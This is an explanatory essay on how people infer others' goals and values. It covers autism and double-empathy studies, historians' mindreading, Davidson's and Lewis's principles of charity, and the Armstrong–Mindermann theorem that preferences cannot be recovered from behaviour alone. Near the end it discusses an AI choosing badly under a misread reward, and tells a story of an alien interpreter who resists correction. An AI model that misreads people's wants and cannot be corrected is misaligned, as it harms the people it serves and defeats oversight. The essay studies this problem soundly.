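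Non-autistic viewers scored higher on animations by non-autistic people than on those by autistic people, while autistic viewers did about equally well on both. Across all viewers, scores averaged 7.1 for animations by non-autistic people and 5.5 for those by autistic people. Viewers therefore understood the animations by autistic people less well, but still grasped some of what they were meant to show.

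Autistic people's triangles moved more jerkily than non-autistic people's, and Edey and colleagues think that viewers interpret a movement partly by how they would move themselves. The two groups showed no sign of having different ideas of what mocking is. Before making each animation, people explained in words what they were going to do, and non-autistic people given only these explanations understood both groups equally well.

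It is less clear why autistic viewers had no advantage with autistic animations. Autistic people may move so differently from one another that their own movements don't help them much in reading each other's. Or they may have learned to read non-autistic movements by living among non-autistic people, as Milton would expect.

*A cross-cultural examination of bi-directional mentalising in autistic and non-autistic adults* (Schuster, Okamoto and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 97 people in Britain and Japan. Non-autistic British adults again did worse with autistic people's animations, but the Japanese groups did not differ. Schuster and colleagues suggest that Japanese people may express less through movement and so rely on it less when they read others. The differences that did appear extended to animations of simple actions, so the difficulty may be with reading movement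 in general rather than with reading mental states.

People can also misread faces and gestures. For *How easy is it to read the minds of people with Autism* (2016), Sheppard, Pillai and colleagues secretly filmed 40 boys and young men, half of them autistic, as a researcher told them a joke, kept them waiting, described her bad day or paid them compliments. Thirty non-autistic adults then watched silent clips of about seven seconds and guessed which of these had happened. They guessed correctly less often for the autistic people in every situation except the joke.

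Showing less doesn't fully explain why autistic people were harder to read, because another group of viewers rated them as less expressive only when they received compliments. They seem to have reacted as strongly as the others but in a different way, though one can't tell from the clips whether they felt the same and expressed it differently or felt something else. Sheppard and colleagues also tested whether viewers' scores were above zero, not whether they were better than guessing, so it is hard to tell how much the viewers still understood.

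### Telling a story and guessing a taste

An earlier study of 72 people suggested that using words does not reduce the difficulty, though it should if the difficulty lies in movements and expressions. Participants passed on a story, as in the game of telephone, and lost details faster when autistic and non-autistic people alternated than when everyone in the chain belonged to the same group.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated this with 311 people at three universities, in chains of six. This time, mixed chains kept as many details as the others. The data were more likely if the type of chain made no difference than if it did, by a factor of about eight for the fictional story and 125 for a factual passage.

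People in mixed chains reported less rapport than people in non-autistic chains, so partners can feel less at ease with each other and still pass on just as much. Crompton and colleagues suggest that the new sample's greater variety in age, background and IQ may have hidden an effect of autism. Some autistic participants may also have worked hard to fit in. A listener can repeat a story without working out what the speaker wants, so the experiment is better evidence about communication than about reading goals. *Communication Efficiency in Autism is Unaffected by Neurotype Match* reports a similar result for a task in which partners worked together to identify things.

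Preferences are closer to values than movements are. *Unpredictable preferences, not flawed learning, drive social misunderstandings in autism*, by the journalist Eric Dolan (2026), describes a study of preferences that Shannon Cahalan, Gabriela Rosenblau and colleagues published in *Nature Mental Health* in June 2026. The researchers first asked 608 people to rate 120 foods and activities, such as sushi and roller skating. Then 191 non-autistic adults and 202 autistic teenagers guessed the ratings of individual teenagers, seeing the actual rating after each guess. Each participant guessed about either autistic or non-autistic teenagers, without knowing which.

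Non-autistic adults and autistic teenagers were both more accurate about non-autistic teenagers than about autistic ones. The double empathy problem predicts this for the adults, but the researchers had expected the autistic teenagers to do better with other autistic people. Both groups improved with practice and seemed to learn in much the same way, by using what they had found out about one item to guess about similar ones.

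Cahalan and colleagues think autistic teenagers were harder to predict because their tastes varied more. Someone who guesses that every teenager likes crisps will be right nine times in ten if nine in ten like them, but only six times in ten if six in ten do, whatever her own taste. This would explain why even autistic guessers made more mistakes about autistic teenagers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the non-autistic guessers were adults and the autistic ones were teenagers.

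Whether this supports Milton depends on how one interprets his theory. An early version of the paper, *Rethinking the double empathy problem*, concludes that the results contradict the theory. A George Washington University press release, *GW Study Provides New Insights into How Autistic and Non-Autistic People Learn* (2026), presents them as new evidence for it. The early version seems more accurate. The results suggest that misunderstandings need not come from a failure to learn about others, but they don't show that people understand their own group best.

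Other tests also offer little support for that prediction. In *Mutual (Mis)Understanding*, 106 adults watched conversations between an autistic and a non-autistic person and tried to infer what each was thinking. Autistic viewers were no better at inferring the thoughts of autistic people, and were less accurate overall. In *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, 235 people judged storytellers' emotions. Neither the viewer's group nor the storyteller's made a significant difference, and there was only a weak hint that autistic viewers had an advantage with autistic storytellers.

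In *The double empathy problem*, Livingston and colleagues (2024) argue that the theory is too poorly defined to yield clear predictions, and they warn against using it in clinics yet. *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, by Bollen and van Grunsven, replies that researchers urgently need the theory as an alternative to mainstream accounts of autism. Milton's basic point, that non-autistic people also misread autistic people, has better support than the idea that similar people always understand each other.

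None of these experiments measured values. A study of patience comes closer, because how much a person will give up to get a reward sooner reflects how much weight they put on the future. In *Dorsomedial and ventromedial prefrontal cortex lesions differentially impact social influence*, healthy adults learned to predict an impulsive person's choices with 81 per cent accuracy and a patient person's with 85 per cent, against 50 per cent for guessing. No participant could have shared both people's preferences, so each must have been predicting at least one person who weighed the future differently.

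### Understanding without concern

Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, manipulation and a lack of remorse. People with psychopathic traits care unusually little about others' welfare. If understanding people required caring about them, those with psychopathic traits should be bad at it and struggle to manipulate anyone.

Yet manipulation is a mark of the disorder, and it usually works only if the manipulator knows what the other person wants or believes. Suppose a swindler persuades a widow to hand over her savings by promising to keep them safe. He doesn't care whether she keeps them, but his fraud depends on knowing that she wants to.

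People who can take another person's point of view may not do so automatically. A swindler may think hard about what a widow wants while he is after her money, and give no thought to how she feels afterwards. He could seem blind to other people's feelings when he is only uninterested in them. Concern for others may therefore affect how often people consider another point of view, even if they can do so without that concern.

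The swindler also wants to keep his own savings, so he could be drawing on that desire to understand the widow's. He doesn't care about her, but they both want money and safety.

### People of the distant past

Historians often have to explain actions that served values they find abhorrent. James McPherson, for example, attributes the secession of the American South to Southerners' fear that Abraham Lincoln and his party threatened slavery. He can offer this explanation without thinking slavery was worth preserving.

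Bricker, in *Thinking about past minds*, uses this example to show how historians rely on mindreading, and argues that it may be less reliable for people in the past than in everyday life. One reason is that historians know what happened next. Southerners in 1860 didn't know that war would break out the following year or that they would lose it. A historian who does know may too readily believe that they feared the outcome. Similarly, a biographer who knows that Richard Nixon's cover-up failed may be too ready to believe that Nixon knew such cover-ups always fail. This is the curse of knowledge again, and it would affect even a historian who shared all of Nixon's values.

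Unfamiliar settings may also make people think less about others' minds. In an experiment that Bricker describes, people imagined helping someone in trouble, such as a person locked out of the house. They reported thinking more about that person's thoughts and feelings when they imagined a place they knew. A historian may likewise think less about the feelings of a Roman official than about those of a modern one. When she does think about them, she may rely on stereotypes about Romans for what she doesn't know.

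Bricker doesn't claim that historians usually get past minds wrong. Years of study may make a period familiar, and careful historians may allow for hindsight, although the people they study can't correct them as a living person could. He proposes giving people either everyday information about someone or the kind a historian would have, and comparing their judgments. Researchers could also check whether historians tend to attribute their own states of mind to people in the past. Until someone runs such tests, it is hard to know how much less reliable mindreading about the past is.

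The philosopher R. G. Collingwood thought that historians could know the past only by re-enacting the thoughts of people who lived then. To understand an edict in the Theodosian Code, a collection of Roman imperial laws, a historian has to not only translate the words but also see the situation as the emperor saw it, consider what else he could have done, and work out why he chose as he did. Re-enactment is close to what simulation theorists describe, and Bricker points out that if people are bad at it, Collingwood's view would put much historical knowledge in doubt.

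But the historian can re-enact the emperor's reasoning without adopting his values. If the edict punishes heretics, she can suppose that heresy angers God and endangers the empire, and see why punishment looked sensible, without believing either claim. She may still misjudge how much the emperor would sacrifice to enforce the edict, since it doesn't show how he weighed religious unity against tax revenue or peace. To learn that, she needs evidence of what he did when these goals conflicted.

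### What all these readers share

People can therefore read someone's goals without sharing that person's values. Even eighteen-month-olds can recognize tastes they don't share, as when they hand over broccoli that they wouldn't eat themselves. It is harder to say how much differing values add to people's mistakes, because many mistakes in these studies had other causes, including unfamiliar movements, varied tastes and hindsight.

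All these readers have human senses, needs and emotions, however different their values. A historian who thinks an emperor's laws monstrous still knows what it is like to be tired, proud or afraid of losing a child, and can use that knowledge to understand him. The swindler can do the same with the widow. So we can't tell from these cases how well a mind without such experiences could work out what people want.

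## Must an interpreter assume that the other person's values are mostly like their own?

A historian who finds a Roman emperor's edict against heretics repugnant may still agree with him about a great deal, including that famine is bad, that people want to live and that a ruler should keep invaders out. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that she couldn't understand him at all without agreement of this kind. Davidson's claim is about what it takes to have beliefs and values that someone else could discover, so experiments on how people understand each other can't settle it.

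### Starting from nothing

Davidson's argument rests on a thought experiment called radical interpretation. An interpreter meets a stranger and knows only what he does, what he says and what is going on around him. From this she has to work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

A host looks out at the balcony and says "Es regnet" to a guest who has never heard his language. She could guess what the words meant if she knew he believed it was raining, and she could tell what he believed if she knew what the words meant, but she knows neither. She can't be sure what he wants either. If he leaves the cushions outside, he may not have noticed the rain, or he may want the rain to wash them.

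An interpreter has to assume something about the other person to get started. Siantonas (2023) traces the usual assumption back to the philosopher Neil Wilson, who in 1959 imagined a man called Charles using the name "Caesar" in five sentences. Charles says, among other things, that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and was married to Boudica. One man fits four of the sentences, but a different man married Boudica. Wilson concluded that Charles means the man who makes most of his sentences true, and named this rule the principle of charity. W. V. Quine applied the rule more widely. He thought that if a translation has a whole tribe making elementary mistakes in logic, the translator is more likely to be wrong than the tribe.

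The guest can use the same principle. She notices that her host says "Es regnet" when it is raining and hardly ever when it is dry, so she takes the sentence to mean that it is raining. In doing so, she assumes that he is usually right about the weather.

### Davidson's argument about values

Davidson extended charity from beliefs to values in "Expressing Evaluations" (1984) and "Judging Interpersonal Interests" (1986), both of which appear in *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson, 2004), the latter slightly altered and with a new title. His argument goes roughly like this:

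1. An interpreter has to work out a person's meanings, beliefs and values together, because the evidence for each depends on assumptions about the others.
2. A belief or desire is about what it is about partly because of its connections with many other beliefs and desires.
3. An interpreter can therefore identify someone's beliefs and desires only by matching them with thoughts of her own that have similar causes and connections.
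4. This matching makes the other person agree with her on many important points, about what is valuable as well as about what is true.
5. There are no further facts about what someone believes or values that the best possible interpretation would miss.

Davidson concludes that two people can disagree about some values only if they agree about many others. He thinks a creature that nobody could ever interpret on the basis of such agreement would have no thoughts at all, rather than strange values.

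To show that beliefs and desires can be worked out together, Davidson borrows a method from the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey. The interpreter starts by finding out which of the stranger's sentences he would rather have true, which she can do before she knows what they mean. Suppose a man would be equally pleased to learn that there will be no nuclear war tomorrow and that he will find a quarter in the street. The thought of a war horrifies him, but the thought of finding no coin hardly bothers him. He must be almost certain that there will be no war, or the news that there won't be one would please him far more. In Jeffrey's theory, the two sides of any question balance out:

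> P(S) × V(S) + P(not S) × V(not S) = 0

P(S) is how likely he thinks it is that sentence S is true, and V(S) is how welcome he would find the news that it is. Suppose peace and finding a coin both have a value of 1. If war has a value of −999, he must think peace 99.9 per cent likely. If finding no coin has a value of −0.01, he must think he has about a 1 per cent chance of finding one. The interpreter can calculate all this from his preferences, as long as they are consistent. She then works out what his sentences mean from what makes him believe them, such as rain. Davidson wanted to show that the evidence could be enough, though he didn't think anyone really learns a language this way.

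Cases of error illustrate the claim that beliefs depend on one another. Someone can be wrong about what cures a disease, but if he had no true beliefs about disease, we would have no reason to think he was talking about disease. Davidson thinks values work similarly. If the guest's translation implies that her host prefers hunger to food and pain to comfort, she should suspect that she is wrong to translate one of the host's words as "pain".

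Davidson allows for plenty of disagreement. People can probably differ more in their preferences than in their beliefs before they stop making sense to each other, and more easily about a particular act than about a general principle. An interpreter may even have to conclude from the rest of the evidence that someone wants the very thing she herself hates. But in "The Objectivity of Values" (1995), Davidson says that a difference in values is genuine only if ignorance or confusion explains it. If so, two well-informed, clear-headed people could never really disagree about their basic values.

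That conclusion is much stronger than his argument supports. Matching beliefs by their causes makes sense because rain tends to make everyone nearby believe it is raining. But the same rain makes a farmer want more and a bride want it to stop. In Davidson's own procedure, the interpreter learns what a sentence means mainly from what leads the stranger to believe it. Once she knows a sentence means "the cushions are wet", she can tell that he wants it to be true, even if she would prefer them dry. She has to assume that his preferences are consistent, but she doesn't have to share them.

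A more general objection comes from the philosopher Barry Stroud, who argued in 1968 that a claim may be false even if we can't think about something without assuming it. *Transcendental Arguments and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* applies this to Davidson's further claim that interpretation already gives us a basis for comparing how strongly different people want things. It concludes that Davidson's argument fails as stated, though a weaker version may survive. Davidson would reply that we have no concept of what people's desires are "really" like apart from what we find through the best interpretation. That reply answers Stroud only if we accept the last step of Davidson's argument, which many people will find harder to believe than the others.

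### Wanting a saucer of mud

In her book *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe gave a good test of how much an interpreter must share with the other person. A man says he wants a saucer of mud. When someone asks what for, he says it isn't for anything and he just wants it.

Most people would keep asking why, for example whether he likes the feel of the mud or whether it reminds him of a place he loves. According to Gosling's *Desirability Characterisations*, Anscombe thought such questions must end with an answer that shows what is desirable about the thing and leaves no point in asking further. If the man says that mud soothes his aching hands, nobody needs to ask why he wants them to stop aching.

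*On Desiring the Desirable* (2009) quotes both parts of Anscombe's requirement. A person must see what he wants "under the aspect of some good", and this good "must really be one of the many forms of good". Someone who wants mud to relieve pain in his hands can be wrong that it will help. But relief from pain has to be a real good, and presumably an interpreter has to recognise it as one to understand him.

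So she doesn't have to see anything good in the mud itself, but it isn't quite enough for her to know that he does. If he said that it was good because it was mud, she would know what he saw in it but still not understand why he wanted it. She needs an answer that she can recognise as a reason for wanting something, even if it wouldn't move her. Anscombe thought that even Satan, who says "Evil be thou my good" in *Paradise Lost*, could give such an answer. If someone asked him what was good about evil, he could say that choosing it keeps his will free. A reader can understand the appeal of freedom and still think that Satan has made a terrible choice.

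Anscombe may be too strict about what people can want. Someone may have a compulsion to collect mud and see nothing good in it, even by his own standards. We could still predict that he would pick up a saucer and head for the garden. But we would have no idea what else would satisfy him, such as whether clay would do.

### Connected reasons and shared foundations

In 1973, Richard Grandy proposed a less demanding assumption, which he called the principle of humanity. An interpreter should assume that another person's beliefs and desires are connected with each other and with the world in much the way her own are, but she doesn't have to assume that the other person is right.

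In Grandy's main example, as Siantonas describes it, Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini and says, "The man with a martini is a philosopher." The man isn't a philosopher, but another man, out of sight in the garden, is a philosopher drinking a martini. Paul has never seen the man in the garden. Anyone in Paul's place would be talking about the man in front of them, so Paul is too, and his remark is false. An interpreter who tried to make as many of Paul's remarks true as possible would wrongly say that he meant the man in the garden.

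The same principle helps with values, as when the historian follows the emperor's reasons for punishing heretics without accepting them. If she couldn't see how his reasons were connected, she could translate every word of the edict and still have no idea what he would do next.

But Grandy also tells the interpreter to consider what she would say, think and do in the other person's position, and it isn't clear how much of her own outlook she should set aside. Someone simulating him faces the same difficulty, because she can't replace her own values with his unless she already knows what his are.

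In *Radical Interpretation*, David Lewis (1974) suggests a way to separate what may differ from what should stay the same. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his whole history and every movement he makes, and asks how these facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis suggests six constraints on the answer. One is charity, and another is that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. The other four mostly concern his language.

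A crude version of charity would give Karl the same beliefs and desires as ours. Lewis prefers a version that allows for differences in experience, which can be written like this:

> Karl's beliefs = M(Karl's evidence), and our beliefs = M(our evidence)
>
> Karl's desires = V(Karl's beliefs), and our desires = V(our beliefs)

M is a method of learning from evidence, and V is a set of basic values, the things someone wants for their own sake. Karl has the same M and V as we do, but different evidence can lead him to different beliefs, which can give him different desires. Suppose the emperor and the historian both care about keeping people fed, but only the emperor believes that heresy causes famine. He may then want to punish heretics while she wants to leave them alone.

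Lewis says that all this holds only approximately, because upbringing can change basic values too. Karl may have learned to like raw eel. We can't work out from common sense exactly how upbringing changes people, so Lewis advises us not to apply the principle too strictly. This concession is sensible, but it means we can't use his kind of charity to determine whether the emperor also valued religious unity for its own sake.

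Lewis (1983) makes more room for unusual people in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*. He compares Karl to a faulty calculator. One of its internal states may mean that it has stored a particular number because that is what the state means in other calculators of the same model, even though the fault stops the state from having its usual effects. Similarly, Karl may want fame because he is in the state that amounts to wanting fame in most people, even if nothing he does makes this the best interpretation of him alone. By the same reasoning, a man might want mud for its own sake, as long as most people's desires made more sense. Lewis's requirement therefore applies mainly to people in general, and a particular person can be an exception.

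### Treating something as rational

Daniel Dennett's intentional stance involves even less agreement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses it alongside Davidson's and Lewis's accounts. We take this stance towards something when we treat it as a rational agent. First we work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given its needs. Then we predict that it will do whatever would best serve those desires if its beliefs were true.

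A woman playing against a chess computer can predict its moves without knowing anything about its program. She assumes that it knows where the pieces are and "wants" to win, then looks for its best move. She can also predict that a spider will go to the side of the web where a fly is struggling by working out what is good for a spider, even though she has no wish to eat flies herself.

With people, the two are harder to tell apart because food, safety and freedom from pain are good for almost everyone, including the interpreter. She can attribute a desire for them either because people need them or because she wants them herself. The results differ only when the other person's needs are unlike her own. Dennett's method also becomes less helpful once these basic needs are met, since it isn't obvious whether a rational person ought to prefer an attractive table or a full bank account.

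### What real interpreters do

In 1989 Alvin Goldman objected that charity doesn't describe how ordinary people interpret each other. One of his examples is an author who says she believes every sentence in her new book, but also believes that it must contain a mistake. Her beliefs can't all be true, so an interpreter who wanted to make her consistent would have to interpret her words differently. Most people take her at her word because they would say the same about a book of their own. Goldman thinks they understand her by simulation, not by assuming that she is rational.

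Davidson himself says that his method isn't a realistic account of what people do, so the objection doesn't refute him. But it does show that his argument alone doesn't establish that everyday mindreading relies on shared values. The two views may also be compatible. In *Charity, Self Interpretation, and Belief*, Jackman (2003) defends a version of charity closer to Wilson's and argues that it is consistent with people interpreting each other by simulation.

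Much also depends on how strictly an interpreter should apply charity. In *Rationality and Charity*, Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett distinguish five versions. The weakest only forbids the interpreter to assume from the start that people are irrational, and the strictest forbids her ever to conclude that they are. A version in between lets her call someone irrational if she has good evidence of what he is doing when he fails to reason well. Henderson (1987), in *The principle of charity and the problem of irrationality*, argues that charity is needed for a first, provisional translation. Once the interpreter knows enough of the speaker's language to ask questions, she can find out that some of his beliefs are foolish without doubting her whole translation.

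This seems right for values too. The guest may begin by assuming that her host wants his dinner hot and his cushions dry. If she later sees him put the cushions out in the rain every week, she should drop the assumption that he wants them dry before she revises what she thinks "rain" means.

### How much agreement an interpreter needs

Charity gives an interpreter good reason to assume that other people's reasons follow a familiar pattern. If a stranger's beliefs had no effect on how he pursued what he wanted, nothing he did could show her what he believed or wanted. Charity also gives her some reason to expect him to care about basic goods such as food, safety and company, because most of a human life would be hard to make sense of if the person didn't care about them. None of these philosophers says exactly how much overlap she needs, and Davidson says the limits are vague.

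The guest has no similar reason to assume that her host agrees with her about any particular value. Davidson says that almost any one of a person's beliefs may be false, but they can't nearly all be false together. If the same is true of values, the host may not care at all about thrift, privacy or what his visitors think of him, and the guest can discover this because she understands enough of what else he wants.

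An interpreter also doesn't have to be moved by the values she attributes to someone else. Davidson says that interpreters share many values with the people they understand, and that an interpreter gives meaning to another person's desires through the role similar thoughts play in her own life. This may mean that a being that had never wanted anything couldn't understand wanting, but it doesn't mean that an interpreter must want everything she understands others to want. A woman who has never wished for revenge can still see why a man has waited ten years for his enemy to come home, because she knows what it is like to be wronged and to want something enough to wait for it.

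## Can a person's goals be read from behaviour alone?

The same behaviour can fit different goals. Suppose that most weeks, a host opens another bottle of wine at eleven on a Tuesday night and has a headache at work the next day. He may care more about long evenings with friends than about headaches, or he may want to go to bed early and be bad at stopping. His friends probably think they know which, but his behaviour is the same in both cases, so they must be relying on something besides it.

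Inverse planning handles such cases by assuming that people usually choose what is best for them, and the principle of charity assumes something similar about their reasons. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that an observer needs some assumption of this kind. Even if she knew what the host would do in every possible situation, she couldn't work out what he wanted without assuming something about what he is likely to want or how well he pursues it.

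Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to build programs that infer what people want from what they do. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such programs have learned from expert drivers and then guided self-driving cars in unfamiliar settings. Many of these programs assume that people act rationally apart from random slips. But people also make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a program that didn't allow for this would, after seeing a mistake often enough, infer that they don't mind its consequences.

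### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function, R, says how much the person wants each action in each situation, on a scale from −1 to 1. The planner, p, turns those wants into actions, and includes all the person's skill, laziness and bias. Together they produce a policy, π, which is a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

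> p(R) = π

An observer sees only a person's behaviour (π) and has to work out both the person's goals, or reward (R), and the planner (p) that turns those goals into actions. Suppose a host always hides his unpaid bills when visitors are due. At least four pairs of planner and reward explain this behaviour equally well.

| Planner | Reward | Why he hides the bills |
|---|---|---|
| Does what he wants most | 1 for hiding them, 0 for leaving them out | He wants them hidden and acts sensibly |
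| Does what he wants least | −1 for hiding them, 0 for leaving them out | He wants them on show and gets it wrong every time |
| Follows a fixed list of actions | 0 for everything | He wants nothing, and hiding them is on the list |
| Takes the largest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he actually does, 0 for anything else | He wants only to do exactly what he does |

The backwards host behaves like an ordinary one because the two reversals cancel out. If −p is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π. This holds even if the host is clumsy and forgetful, because the backwards planner fails exactly as often as the ordinary one succeeds.

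Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any set of wants, some planner would produce that behaviour from those wants. They call the proof trivial, and the fixed list is enough for it. The list ignores the reward, so it produces the same policy whatever the reward is. The host could therefore want anything, or nothing, and behave the same way.

Some uncertainty about rewards is harmless, since doubling all the host's rewards wouldn't change what he does. Some disappears when an observer sees a rational person in enough different settings. But these four hosts behave identically in every setting, so watching for longer doesn't help. Asking them doesn't help either, because answering a question is also behaviour. The backwards host would say that he wants the bills hidden, because that is what he least wants to say.

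An AI that guessed wrong could do a lot of harm. Suppose it has to arrange the host's evening, and the best arrangement is worth 10 to him and the worst is worth 0. If it chooses one worth 6, it falls 4 short of the best. If his wants are really the reverse, the worst arrangement becomes the best, and the same choice falls 6 short. Whichever arrangement the AI chooses, the two shortfalls add up to 10, so at least one of them must be 5 or more. Earlier work by Tom Everitt and colleagues showed more generally that, whatever an AI does, its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward it can't rule out.

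### Choosing the simplest explanation

Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. This rule, Occam's razor, seems to count against a host who gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann tested it by measuring the complexity of a planner and reward as the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

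1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can get the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. The fixed-list pair is just the policy with a reward of zero attached, so it is about as simple as a pair can be.
3. The backwards pair is the true pair with two minus signs added, so it is about as complex as the true pair.
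4. The true pair is probably more complex than the fixed list, because it also has to show which of the person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are.

Someone who prefers the simplest pair will therefore tend to choose the fixed list, and will have little reason to prefer the true host to the backwards one. Measuring the programs' running time as well as their length doesn't solve the problem.

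The first three steps hold for any computer language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with examples. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A true account of what those people wanted would have to include how much of each price was due to the digits, and why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The fixed list doesn't include this information because nothing counts as a mistake under it.

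Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher, objected that a similar argument would make Occam's razor useless in physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions. Someone could instead propose that the universe began as an empty void, with a single law listing everything that happens afterwards. That "law" is hardly longer than the list of events, but nobody thinks this is a reason to stop looking for simple laws. The shortest way to write the list may be to give the real laws and starting conditions and let a computer work out the rest. Similarly, the shortest way to write down everything the host does may be to describe his wants and weaknesses. If so, the fixed list of his actions would contain the true pair of wants and weaknesses, and would be slightly longer than that pair.

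Armstrong replied that the true pair has to produce both the host's behaviour and an account of his mistakes. Unless there is a simple way to calculate the mistakes from the behaviour, the true pair must be longer, and nobody has found such a way. Kokotajlo thought this assumed what Armstrong was trying to prove. Neither settled the fourth step, but the backwards host doesn't depend on it, since two minus signs never add much length. Armstrong also admitted that a tiny amount of extra information would be enough to rule out the fixed list and the other silly pairs in the table. Slightly less silly pairs would then take their place, however.

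### Alice plays poker

Armstrong and Mindermann also give a more realistic example than the backwards host. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he has four tens, which is very unlikely, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice can either call, in which case they compare hands, or fold and let him win.

She may want to win the money, or she may want Bob and think that winning big would put him in a good mood. Her best move also depends on how she judges his hand. She will expect to win if she goes by the odds, but to lose if she goes by his manner.

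| | She goes by the odds and expects to win | She goes by Bob's manner and expects to lose |
|---|---|---|
| She wants the money | Call | Fold |
| She wants to lose to Bob | Fold | Call |

Alice calls either because she wants money and trusts the odds or because she wants Bob and trusts her reading of him. Her call rules out the other two of the four combinations of desire and belief, but we can't tell from it what she wants or what she believes. Davidson's interpreter had the same difficulty with the man who left his cushions in the rain.

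In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong thinks that watching Alice for longer would normally settle whether she wants Bob or money, but only because we already assume a lot about people. We could see how she reacts when Bob flirts with her, what she tells her closest friends, or what she does if she glimpses his cards. But an Alice who wants Bob could behave in every situation exactly like someone who wants money. She would ignore his flirting, tell her friends that she finds him dull, and fold if she saw that he had four tens. We don't consider this possibility because no human is like that, and we didn't learn this from watching Alice.

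Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs also affects how well an observer can predict its behaviour. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much an agent's behaviour reveals about what it believes about the world. When conditions change, an observer may be able to predict only a range of possible actions.

### Why people usually manage

Armstrong and Mindermann call what the observer has to add a normative assumption, because it includes a view of what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. Full rationality is one such assumption, but researchers have also found less drastic ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions that the reward is exactly identifiable in its models of choice if the observer knows some way of acting that would bring the person zero reward on average in every situation. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi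 and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, assume that a person may act badly at first but improves with practice. Under precise assumptions about how she improves, they prove that some methods will identify what she wants, and that in other cases no method can guarantee it.

People often agree about what someone wants, though they seldom think about any of this. *Humans interpreting humans* gives some everyday examples. If a man turns red, shouts at you and punches you in the face, he is probably angry with you. If a friend tells you an intimate secret, she probably trusts you. Nearly everyone would accept these statements, although the theorem implies that nobody could have derived them from behaviour alone.

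Armstrong's explanation is that people have inherited much the same "empathy module", a mechanism that takes in someone's behaviour and produces a judgment about what that person wants and how rational they are. He writes it like this:

> E_H(h_K) ≈ E_J(h_K) ≈ E_K(ȟ_K)

Two observers, H and J, watch a person K, whose behaviour in ordinary circumstances is h_K. H applies his empathy module, E_H, to this behaviour, and the result, E_H(h_K), is what H thinks K wants. J uses a similar module and reaches a similar answer. K applies her own module to ȟ_K, which includes her thoughts, and comes to much the same conclusion. For example, two guests may both think that their host is ashamed of his debts, and he would agree.

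The module is a shared way of interpreting people, and those who share it may have different values. One guest may think debt is shameful and the other may think it is normal, but both can tell that the host is ashamed. Armstrong thinks these judgments lead to good predictions because the mechanism that predicts behaviour evolved along with the module.

Armstrong's account is close to simulation theory, since he thinks people assess others largely with the machinery they use to assess themselves. He offers no experimental evidence for a single inherited module. If Cecilia Heyes is right that people acquire mindreading from their culture, they might agree just as well, at least within one culture. The argument from the theorem depends only on this agreement, wherever it comes from.

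The agreement is also imperfect. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. According to Armstrong, Americans tend to refer to a person's character and Indians to the circumstances. The module can also be wrong, as when people think a storm is angry with them. Armstrong expects it to work worst in situations unlike those in which people evolved, such as dealing with artificial minds or with humans who have altered their own minds.

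Keeping values out of the interpretation is also harder than the formula implies. To decide whether the host's late bottle is a choice or a lapse, an observer has to judge what a sensible person would want on a Tuesday night. Someone who disapproves of drinking may more easily see a lapse, while someone who loves parties may see a choice. Armstrong gives a similar example about software that detects clickbait. The programmers who choose the training examples have to decide which articles people click on but don't really want to read. They are building their own judgment into the program, though they may feel that they are only fixing errors.

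If what a person wants depends on interpretation, it is unclear what it means to be wrong about it. In *Dehumanisation errors*, Armstrong answers that an error is a departure from how humans generally interpret one another, which he takes to be roughly the same everywhere. This lets him say that someone who sees a rival group as united and wicked has misread it. But he can't then use agreement between observers as evidence that they are right, because on his account being right is little more than agreeing with other observers.

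### An alien who can't be corrected

If people understand each other by using the same module, someone without it might not understand them at all. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted this. He argued that a human could safely help an alien by first learning how its mind worked, and acting very cautiously in the meantime. She would make some mistakes, but probably not disastrous ones. Shah found it surprising that a very intelligent person might be unable to learn an alien theory of mind, and the impossibility theorem didn't change his view.

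Armstrong replied with a story about an alien, also called Alice, who comes to study human beings. She notices that people say different things in public than in private, and different things when they are emotional than when they are calm. Members of her own species are sincere when they speak in public and with strong feeling, so she concludes that humans are too.

She finds plenty of evidence for this. People write calmly about how authentic strong emotions are, which she takes as an accidental admission of the truth. They praise powerful people in public and mock them in private, but they also obey them. Their behaviour seems to fit the praise, so she decides that the mockery must be a way of bonding with friends. She has theories to explain why people often contradict themselves in public, but she finds their private contradictions much harder to explain.

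We would probably first think to take her aside and calmly explain her mistake. She would ignore this, because she already believes that calm, private statements mean nothing. She might even agree with us out of politeness, calmly and in private, and we might not realise for a long time that she hadn't changed her mind. If we shouted the explanation in public instead, other people would be shouting other things. Our outburst would also seem odd to her because we had planned it calmly beforehand. She would conclude that emotional speeches planned in private are insincere. She would be right about that, which would make her harder to correct.

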